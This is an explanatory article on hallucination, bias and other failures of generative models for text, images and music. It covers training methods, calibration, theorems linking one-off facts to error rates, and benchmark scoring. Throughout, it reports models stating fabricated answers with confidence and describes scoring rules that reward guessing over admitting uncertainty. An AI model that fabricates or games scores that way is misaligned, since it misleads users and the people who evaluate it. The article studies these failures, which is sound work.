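# Hallucination, bias and other limitations of generative models for text, images and music

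## How do generative models work, and what counts as a failure?

Generative models are computer programs that produce new text, images or sound after training on large collections of existing material. They include chatbots, image generators that work from a written description, and services that turn lyrics into a song. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's image tools alone produce 4 billion pictures a week. The characteristic failures of generative models are false statements, skewed depictions of people and cultures, and poor results on requests unlike most of their training data.

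*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines a deep generative model as a neural network that learns a probability distribution over data such as images, text or audio. The distribution gives every possible text or picture a number for how likely it is. Nobody can write down the true distribution of, say, all photographs, so training adjusts the network until its own distribution is close to the one the examples came from. The model then generates something new by drawing a sample from its distribution. The training goal does not include truth, so a false sentence can be very probable.

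### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities the network assigned to its tokens.

Given the prompt "Ada Lovelace was born on", a model might assign a probability of 0.97 to "December" and then 0.98 to "10", because many texts give the date (the numbers here are invented for illustration). The full date then has a probability of 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.95. If the prompt instead names a village schoolteacher whom the training data barely mention, the probabilities spread out over the calendar. The most likely month might be October, at 0.10, and the most likely day in it the 12th, at 0.05, which gives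 the date a probability of 0.005, or one in 200. The software still has to pick something, and "was born on October 12" sounds as certain as the date for Lovelace.

The model learns these probabilities by minimizing a penalty. For each token in the training text, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is 0.03 for a token given a probability of 0.97, 2.3 for one given 0.10, and infinite for one given zero. As Lai and colleagues explain, this forces the model to put some probability wherever the data have any. It learns to give some probability to many continuations, including many that are wrong in a particular case.

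### Pretraining, post-training and calibration

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict or reconstruct a very large dataset. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes pretraining a language model of that name on 25 trillion tokens. A pretrained language model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, because a plausible continuation of a question may be another question.

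Post-training shapes how the model responds. It typically starts with fine-tuning on example prompts and good responses. Next, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that its responses score higher. Nvidia used a reward model in this way to improve the conversational quality of Nemotron. Direct preference optimization, a newer method, skips the reward model and learns directly from the compared pairs. Lai and colleagues describe a version of this method for image generators.

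A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 70% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about 700 should be correct. The confidence can be implicit, in the token probabilities, or explicit, in a phrase such as "I am 70% sure", and the two need not match. Even a perfectly calibrated model can be wrong most of the time. If it always gave its most likely date for obscure schoolteachers, and each date had a 1 in 200 chance of being right, it would be wrong 199 times out of 200. To avoid these errors, it would have to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know.

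Abstention also has a limit, because a model can avoid making a false statement and still fail at its task. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) make this point in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* against a statistical theory that treats hallucination mainly as a calibration problem. They imagine a program that operates web pages and whose internal picture of one page is missing the "Submit" button. Good calibration might lead the program to report that it is unsure how to proceed, but the form would still not be sent.

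### From noise to a picture

Most image generators use diffusion rather than predicting one token after another. During training, software mixes each image with random noise, in proportions that range from almost all image to almost all noise. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and learns to estimate what noise to remove. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, with broad shapes appearing before details.

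Current systems save computation by working on a compressed version of the image. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes this process in the Qwen-Image models, where a network gradually turns noise into a clean compressed image and a decoder then expands it into pixels.

The caption alone steers this process weakly. Without further help, as *Token Perturbation Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2025) notes, the results tend to be blurry. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance. In training, the software blanks out the caption at random, typically one time in ten, so the same network learns to work both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation it makes both estimates and exaggerates the difference between them:

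guided estimate = estimate without prompt + *w* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

Suppose the estimate for one value in the picture is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. A weight *w* of 1 gives 0.5, the ordinary estimate with the prompt, while a weight of 4 gives 1.4. Lai and colleagues report that a high weight makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but usually makes them less varied. This matters for how image generators depict people, because stereotyped depictions lack variety.

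The prompt enters the network as embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, image or recording so that similar items lie close together. Raw data lack this property. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) describes an image as a grid of height times width times three color values, or about 3 million numbers for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Shifting a photograph of a dog slightly to the left changes a large share of these numbers. The subject is still the same, so a good embedding hardly changes. Researchers therefore also use embeddings for measurement, for instance to estimate how well a picture fits its prompt.

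Diffusion and token prediction can each be used for more than one medium. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) covers both approaches to image generation, including systems that turn a picture into a sequence of tokens and predict them in order. Some systems combine the two approaches, such as the design described in the model card *Cosmos3 Super Text2Image*, which writes text token by token and produces images, video and audio by removing noise.

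### Two ways to make a song

Music generators that output audio have to produce very long sequences, since two minutes of stereo sound at CD quality contain more than 10 million numbers. One way to shorten them is to use a neural codec, a network that compresses a recording into a short sequence of tokens and can turn such a sequence back into sound. *Towards Hallucination-Free Music* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) sets out to improve a system that represents a two-minute song with 3,000 tokens. A language model predicts the tokens one by one from the lyrics and a sample recording that sets the style. Zhang and colleagues blame this procedure for some of the errors, since a small mistake early in the song becomes part of the context for everything after it.

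The other solution is diffusion on a compressed recording. As with images, the model starts with noise and denoises it repeatedly to produce a compressed song, which a decoder converts to sound. The song generators ACE-Step and DiffRhythm use diffusion.

### Three kinds of failure

Fabrication means inventing something specific that does not exist. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885", about an animal that never existed. For images, *RODS* (2025) lists people with extra fingers and satellite pictures that show floodwater over dry land. In a generated song, the voice may sing phrases that are not in the supplied lyrics.

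Skewed representation concerns how often groups, places and cultures appear in a model's output, and how they are portrayed. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) cites research in which language models completed Arabic prompts with ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne. An image generator may draw "a doctor" as a man in a white coat every time. A music generator would show the same fault if it answered every request for wedding music with a Western pop ballad.

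A single output, such as one image of a male doctor, cannot show that a model is skewed. Even a hundred male doctors in a row show a skew only relative to a baseline, which could be the share of men among real doctors, their share in the training images, or an even split. The choice of baseline can change whether the model counts as skewed. A model that reproduced the proportions in its training images exactly would match the second baseline but might not match either of the others.

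The remaining kind of failure is poor performance on rare or unfamiliar inputs, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs when they differ from anything in the training data. A language model may give an outdated answer about an event that happened after its training data end. According to *RODS*, a medical imaging model trained mostly on scans of healthy patients may remove a tumor from a scan. A music model asked for Balinese gamelan, whose tunings do not match the keys of a piano, might produce it in piano tuning. This kind of failure is defined by the input and fabrication by the output, but the two overlap because invented answers often result from unfamiliar questions.

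### Unfaithful and untrue

A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true is usually called a "hallucination", but researchers disagree about what the term covers. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers on the subject and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but four had done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues would not count "I don't know" as a hallucination, and would sort the remaining errors by whether rephrasing the question corrects them. Excluding "I don't know" seems sensible, since an admission of doubt gives the reader a reason to check.

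Researchers disagree more deeply about what a model's statement has to match. Research on summaries compares it with the source document, while research on question answering compares it with the facts. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a newspaper article that wrongly reports that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which in fact went to Jon Fosse. A summary that repeats the error is faithful to the article but untrue, while one that silently substitutes Fosse is true but unfaithful. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also notes that faithfulness and truth overlap but are not identical. Which one matters more depends on the user, since someone checking what the newspaper printed, for example, needs the summary to keep the error.

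In the older terminology, an "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the supplied source, while an "extrinsic" one adds something that the source can neither confirm nor refute, and which may be true. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for language models, keeps the word "extrinsic" but compares the model's output with its training data instead. A figure for extrinsic hallucination could therefore be based on either definition.

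Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who reports hallucinations should state what counts as the reference (a document, a database, the real world), which part of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. A checker then splits the output into separate claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. The output counts as a hallucination if any claim is false. The rule about conflicts matters in one of their examples, where a model is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that a fictional character has no real address. That answer is wrong if the passage takes precedence and correct if the real world does. Liu and colleagues concede that the scheme still requires judgment, because someone has to choose the reference and divide the text into claims. It does explain how a model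 can improve on tests of summaries while getting worse on tests of facts, since the two kinds of test use different references.

### What a picture or a song has to match

A sentence about a Nobel Prize can be false, but whether a picture of a doctor counts as a failure depends on the standard used to judge it. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) traces the word "hallucination" in computer vision to super-resolution, the task of sharpening a coarse image. Adding plausible detail is the goal of that task, so the word did not originally mean a failure.

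One possible standard is the prompt. Most tests of image generators measure prompt fidelity, which is how far the picture contains what the user asked for. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) proposes also counting what the model adds, such as oranges in "a bowl of apples" or the white tiers of "a wedding cake" when the user mentioned neither color nor shape. Taken literally, this definition would make every picture a failure, because no prompt specifies everything and a cake has to have some color. The paper's examples are persuasive because the same addition recurs, which makes many of them cases of skewed representation.

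The multimodal survey counts any conflict with the prompt or with established knowledge of the world as a hallucination. This definition covers a hand with six fingers, but it is unclear when a user asks for a pig with wings, because following the prompt means contradicting biology. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) instead defines a hallucination statistically, as an output that has practically no chance of occurring in the real data. A hand with six fingers would usually meet that definition, but an image of a male doctor would not, however often the model produced one. The winged pig might also count as a hallucination, even though the user asked for it.

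Failure is even harder to judge in music. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (Lerch, Arthur and colleagues, 2025) points out that a generated piece usually has no single correct version to compare it with. Sound quality is also open to dispute, since distortion may be a defect in one recording and intended in another. Text prompts help less than they do for pictures, because the words people use for music have no fixed meaning and describe many properties at once. Lyrics are an exception. Zhang and colleagues define hallucination in songs as a mismatch with the prompt, and check for it by comparing the sung words with the supplied ones. Other aspects of a piece are often judged against a musical tradition. For example, a generated chorale in the style of Bach can break the rules of that style, but Lerch and colleagues caution that a listener without training may not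 hear the difference.

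## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave wrong answers instead of replying "I don't know" or requesting context. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, think such answers have two causes. Pretraining produces a model that guesses when it lacks a fact, and the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. They prove the claim about pretraining mathematically, under simplifying assumptions. The claim about tests rests on a survey of benchmarks and one experiment.

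### From judging answers to generating them

Any language model can double as a judge of answers. It gives every possible response a probability, so one can set a threshold and count the responses above it as valid and the rest as errors. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this judge on a mixture. Half the items are valid responses, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are wrong responses picked at random from all the plausible ones. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of plausible wrong responses. For any language model, and training text without a single error, they prove that

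error rate in generation ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid responses ÷ plausible wrong responses) − calibration gap

A model that often fails to tell valid responses from wrong ones must therefore often generate wrong ones, unless one of the subtracted terms is large. One of these terms, the ratio of valid to wrong responses, is large only when there are few possible wrong answers, as with a true-or-false question. For a birthday, the ratio is tiny because 364 dates are wrong.

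The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives to responses it rates above the threshold and those responses' actual share of the training data. Pretraining tends to close this gap, because if these responses had too much probability in total, scaling their probabilities down by the same factor would reduce the penalty that training minimizes. Having a small gap is a weaker condition than full calibration, because it involves only one threshold.

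If a schoolteacher's birthday never appears in the training data and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, each date gets 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. Its only error is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No response lies above the threshold, so the calibration gap is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

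The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half mixture. A wrong response above the threshold makes up at least twice as large a share of the model's output as of the test. A calibrated model must place as much total probability on responses below the threshold as the training data do. The few valid responses there can each receive only a small amount of that probability, so nearly all of it falls on wrong ones.

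In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) raises the objection to the theorem that a model could answer "I don't know" to everything and never state a falsehood. Pretraining would not produce such a model, but the theorem allows for it through the calibration gap. The model would give one response a probability of 1, while the training data contain that response far less often, so the gap would be huge and the bound would fall to zero.

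Missing facts are only one reason for a high misclassification rate. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked in ten trials how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3. The model receives tokens rather than letters, which makes letters awkward to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly found one D. A better method fixed this error, but it could not fix one caused by a missing fact, such as an unrecorded birthday.

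### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how often a model will make errors, we need to know how many facts its training data leave out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the data. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once. A record chosen at random then has a 20% chance of being a species that doesn't appear in the other 99. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is therefore also about 20%.

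Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the share of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. It can only guess at those, and 364 guesses in 365 will be wrong. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. These need not be the facts that appeared once, which the model may have memorized and which only indicate how many others are missing. Country capitals all appear many times, so their singleton rate is zero and the theorem gives no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

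Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of this lower bound, without questions or abstention, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* adds abstention and shows that the bound can hardly be raised. It constructs a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen. For each remaining question, the model says "I don't know" as often as people would in the training text, and otherwise guesses at random. With a singleton rate of 20%, it errs on just under 20% of birthday facts, apart from sampling error. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not eliminate these errors, because a calibrated model would still guess the rest of the time.

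The guarantee is weaker for small datasets because the full theorem subtracts a further term, which shrinks as the number of training examples grows. With a million examples, this term is about 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed minimum from 20% to about 8%. With a billion, the minimum is about 19%.

### What the singleton rate leaves out

The theorem assumes that each fact has only one wording and that users' questions resemble those in the training data. Neither is true in practice, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to produce more errors. The theorem also assumes that correct answers follow no pattern. If a person's name hints at their nationality, for example, a model can guess the nationality better than chance, and the theorem's minimum error rate no longer holds.

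The original framework also had an odd notion of truth. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that it counts anything that can occur in the source of the training documents as a fact. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it made a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2026 theorem avoids this result by taking the set of valid responses as given, but it leaves open who decides what is valid.

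A more serious gap is that invented references, one of the best-known kinds of fabrication, do not fit the singleton account, as Kalai and colleagues admit. Authors publicize their work, so a book or article usually appears on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet models have often invented references. This does not contradict the theorem, which sets a minimum rate of fabrication but no maximum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse place to store titles than a database.

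*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) offers a theory of how such storage fails. It considers a model that has seen every fact it needs and may reject everything else, but has limited memory for facts that follow no pattern. With *b* bits of memory per fact, the model does best under the usual training penalty by giving the same high confidence to all the facts and to a fraction 2^−*b* of the false claims. At 10 bits per fact, this is one false claim in 1,024, so the model would accept about 10,000 of ten million plausible but nonexistent book titles. No confidence threshold can remove these without also removing the real titles, because both have the same confidence.

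Guo and Li fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 real book numbers (ISBNs) or random 13-digit codes. In twelve runs, the information it stored about them was only 14–22% above the theoretical minimum for the error rates it reached. They did not study the references that chatbots invent, so their theory is only a possible explanation for those. The theory does show that a model can fabricate with confidence even when its training data are complete.

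### Testing the singleton relation

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation between one-off facts and errors. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts, each combining items such as an actor, a co-star, a title and a year. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. This slope of about one half is consistent with the bound because the models also became less calibrated. Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on made-up biographies, and again found fewer false statements when fewer biographies appeared only once. The numbers varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns treat the relation as qualitative, and a developer could not use it to predict the error rate of a particular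 chatbot.

They also tested the role of calibration. Near the end of training, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times, which made the model overconfident about those. In one small model, T5-Small, the rate of false statements fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. This is consistent with the theorem, in which a larger calibration gap lowers the minimum rate of false statements. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition made hallucination worse, and early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. The journal lists Kalai and Vempala as the reviewers of the study, so tests by researchers less connected to the theory are stronger evidence.

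In one such test, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose a material's chemical formula from its properties, and varied how many combinations of elements appeared only once in training. On materials held back from the same database, a higher share of combinations that appeared only once led the model gpt-oss-20b to produce more wrong formulas, as the theory predicts, but also more correct formulas that it had not seen in training. Both results depend on the model going beyond its training data. It can find correct new formulas because regularities in chemistry make some unseen formulas much more likely to be right than others, whereas no unseen birthday is more likely than another.

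### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, and Vempala sees no reason in principle why it could not eliminate hallucination. Kalai and colleagues say hallucination persists after post-training largely because of how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore always has a higher expected score than abstaining, because a guess might be right.

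Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention scores zero. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, a guess scores *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points on average. Guessing therefore scores better than abstaining only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The table applies this to a model with a 60% chance of being right.

| Penalty *L* | Guess if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score for a guess at 60% | Better choice at 60% |
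|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Guess |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even so, WildBench's instructions to the model that grades the answers suggest a 3 or 4 out of 10 for an unhelpful answer, and a 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains hallucinations.

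A model can have higher accuracy than another while making far more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5. A program that always abstained would score higher than both, with zero. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's was 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had scored lower before mainly because it abstained more often.

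Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rules for errors and abstentions in each test question, which they call an open rubric. For example, the instructions might be that wrong answers lose one point and that the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. They want to add such rules to the benchmarks that developers already use, because special hallucination tests seldom appear on the main leaderboards. Some human exams have long used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

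To see how scoring affects the case for a remedy, they ran SimpleQA on four frontier models in February 2026. The remedy was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Each cell below shows the average score without the check, then an arrow, then the average score with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
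|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowered every model's score, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the check raised every score whether or not the rule was stated, so the penalty alone was enough to make it worthwhile. Stating the rule also helped separately, because the models adjusted to it. Without the check, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score under the penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

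In the "rule stated, no penalty" column, the instructions told the models never to abstain, so the researchers had each model choose the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in that column therefore do not show that abstaining leaves a model's score unharmed. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though they had been told the rule. They were too confident for penalties that large and would have done better by never answering.

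The experiment shows which remedies a scoreboard would favor, but not that scoreboards made the models guess in the first place. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and comparing them. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how sure an answer has to be, so a model that follows stated rules well might still misjudge an ordinary conversation. Under the proposal, leaderboards would penalize caution less, but the effect on everyday use is untested.

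### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can be free of hallucinations. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a "ground truth" function that gives the correct output for every input, and they prove that no model can learn every such function that a computer could calculate. A model for general use will therefore sometimes be wrong.

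*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a proof of this kind, using a method from Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. The proof numbers all possible models and all possible inputs. It then defines the correct answer to the first input as something other than the first model's output, the correct answer to the second input as something other than the second model's output, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. The proof relies on a ground truth constructed specifically so that no model matches it, and it doesn't estimate how often a chatbot will get a birthday or a court case wrong.

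*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which a single ground truth makes every model fail on infinitely many inputs. But as the title suggests, infinitely many failures can still be rare. For example, a model that failed only on prompts longer than a trillion characters would fail on infinitely many prompts without any user noticing.

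In the 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered only what these covered and otherwise said "I don't know". The proofs do not rule this out, because Xu and colleagues' definition counts an abstention as a hallucination whenever it differs from the ground truth, whereas avoiding falsehoods is easy if "I don't know" is always acceptable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for the public, also states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Yet *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a guide from the university library at Illinois Tech, cites the 2025 version and tells readers that hallucinations are inevitable.

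The counterexample settles the question in principle, but a program that declines to answer almost everything is of little use. In practice, it matters how many good answers a model has to give up to avoid bad ones. Guo and Li show that, at the limit of what a fixed amount of memory allows, a model can accept fewer false claims only by rejecting more true ones. A stricter threshold cannot ease this trade-off, but it can be eased with more memory for facts or with documents supplied alongside the question.

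### Signals of knowledge inside the model

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal sign of what it knows. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports finding one with sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into many simpler patterns. Some patterns show whether the model recognizes a particular athlete or film. When the researchers artificially strengthened or weakened these patterns, the model refused to answer questions about people it knew, or invented details about people it did not. This intervention provides stronger evidence than a correlation would. The researchers found the patterns in a pretrained model, and the same patterns controlled refusals in its chat version, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

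Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces circuits, or groups of connected internal features, that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names and determine whether the model answers or responds that it doesn't know. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined unfamiliar questions by default, but "known entity" circuits could override that default and sometimes did so wrongly.

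These findings support the view that models can learn to abstain, since they already have part of the mechanism for it. They also suggest how abstention can fail. A model might recognize a researcher's name well enough to switch off its refusal without knowing the title of the researcher's dissertation, and then have to guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation for the 2025 version of their paper, each invented one. They did not examine the circuits involved, so it is unknown whether a familiar name triggered those answers.

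## How often do language models fabricate?

The hallucination rates that companies and testers published for leading language models in 2026 run from 2% to 86%. The 2% comes from OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the announcement first gave 4.2% and that OpenAI changed it to 2% the same day. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the 86% score to GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. That score is a share of only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and is equivalent to about 37% of all the questions.

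A measured fabrication rate depends on how hard the questions are, what the tester counts, and what total the tester divides that count by. Few tests separate fabrication from other errors, so a wrong date for a real treaty usually counts the same as an invented court case.

### Questions answered from memory

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test behind the 86%. The test originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources and keeps those that are hard for leading models. The model being tested has no search engine or documents and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. A second language model grades each answer.

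One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the grader records that it did not attempt the question. With *c* correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, the three scores are:

accuracy = *c* ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

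net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly, 12%. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%. (Both published scores are rounded, so the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.) The share of its answers that were wrong is more useful to a user deciding whether to trust one. Fable gave about 91 full answers per hundred questions, and 12 of those, or 13%, were wrong.

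The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined to answer. Its accuracy would rise to 80% and its errors would stay at 12%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so Fable's combined score from the two would fall slightly, from 10.04 points to 10.00, even though it had improved. Kalai and colleagues wanted the main leaderboards to penalize errors. This one does, but the penalty is distorted for highly accurate models because the hallucination rate is a share of only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly.

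The net score and the hallucination rate can also rise together in real models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the test than Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. In that case, the model did guess more often when unsure.

At the other end of the scale, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have hallucination rates of 4% at some settings. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is next with 8%. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model of about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. Models this small know few of the answers, so they can only get such rates by declining most questions. A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a score of zero would have ranked fourth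 among the 36 models they first tested. The Gemini models' rate is more impressive because, whatever their accuracy, it means they answered fewer than 4% of all the questions wrongly, about a third of Fable's figure or less.

Scores have risen quickly. In November 2025 the best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three models scored above zero. A year later the best score is 67, even though Artificial Analysis has since cut the test to 3,000 questions and removed those that had become too easy. Training on leaked questions does not seem to explain the rise. Some questions are public and others private, and across 86 models the average difference in net score between the two sets was 0.2 points.

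Fable's scores, however, include some answers from an older model, which Artificial Analysis uses as a "fallback" in its tests. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the fallback, Opus 4.8, had answered 9% of the questions in place of Claude Fable 5.

### The effect of instructions and search

The instruction to answer only if confident matters a great deal. Epoch AI, a research group, runs a test with the opposite instruction. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the test uses 1,000 short questions that Google selected and corrected from OpenAI's SimpleQA. Since August 2026, Epoch has included a note with each question that this is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. It chose the wording after trying nine versions on 12 models.

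Epoch added a note asking models to guess because they differed widely in how often they declined to answer. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the models Epoch retested, the note reduced the average rate of declining from 15% to under 1%. Epoch's scores now measure how many facts a model can recall or guess, which makes comparisons of knowledge fairer, but they can't measure how often a model would make something up without being asked to guess.

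SimpleQA is of little use for testing models that can search the web. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HALLUHARD* that GPT-5 with reasoning and search reached 95.1% on the original set. About 3% of the reference answers are probably wrong, so even a perfect model would score only about 97%. Every SimpleQA question has one short, undisputed answer, which a search engine can often find directly. A lawyer's question about which precedents support an argument is harder, because the answer may depend on several long documents.

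### Long answers with citations

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to be difficult even for models that can use search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. The model being tested has to cite a source for every factual claim. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers.

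Another program then checks the answers. It extracts each answer's individual claims and their citations, then samples five claims. For each claim, it searches the web up to five times, downloads the full text of promising pages and PDFs, and picks out the passages closest to the claim. GPT-5-mini then checks whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists, but SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time.

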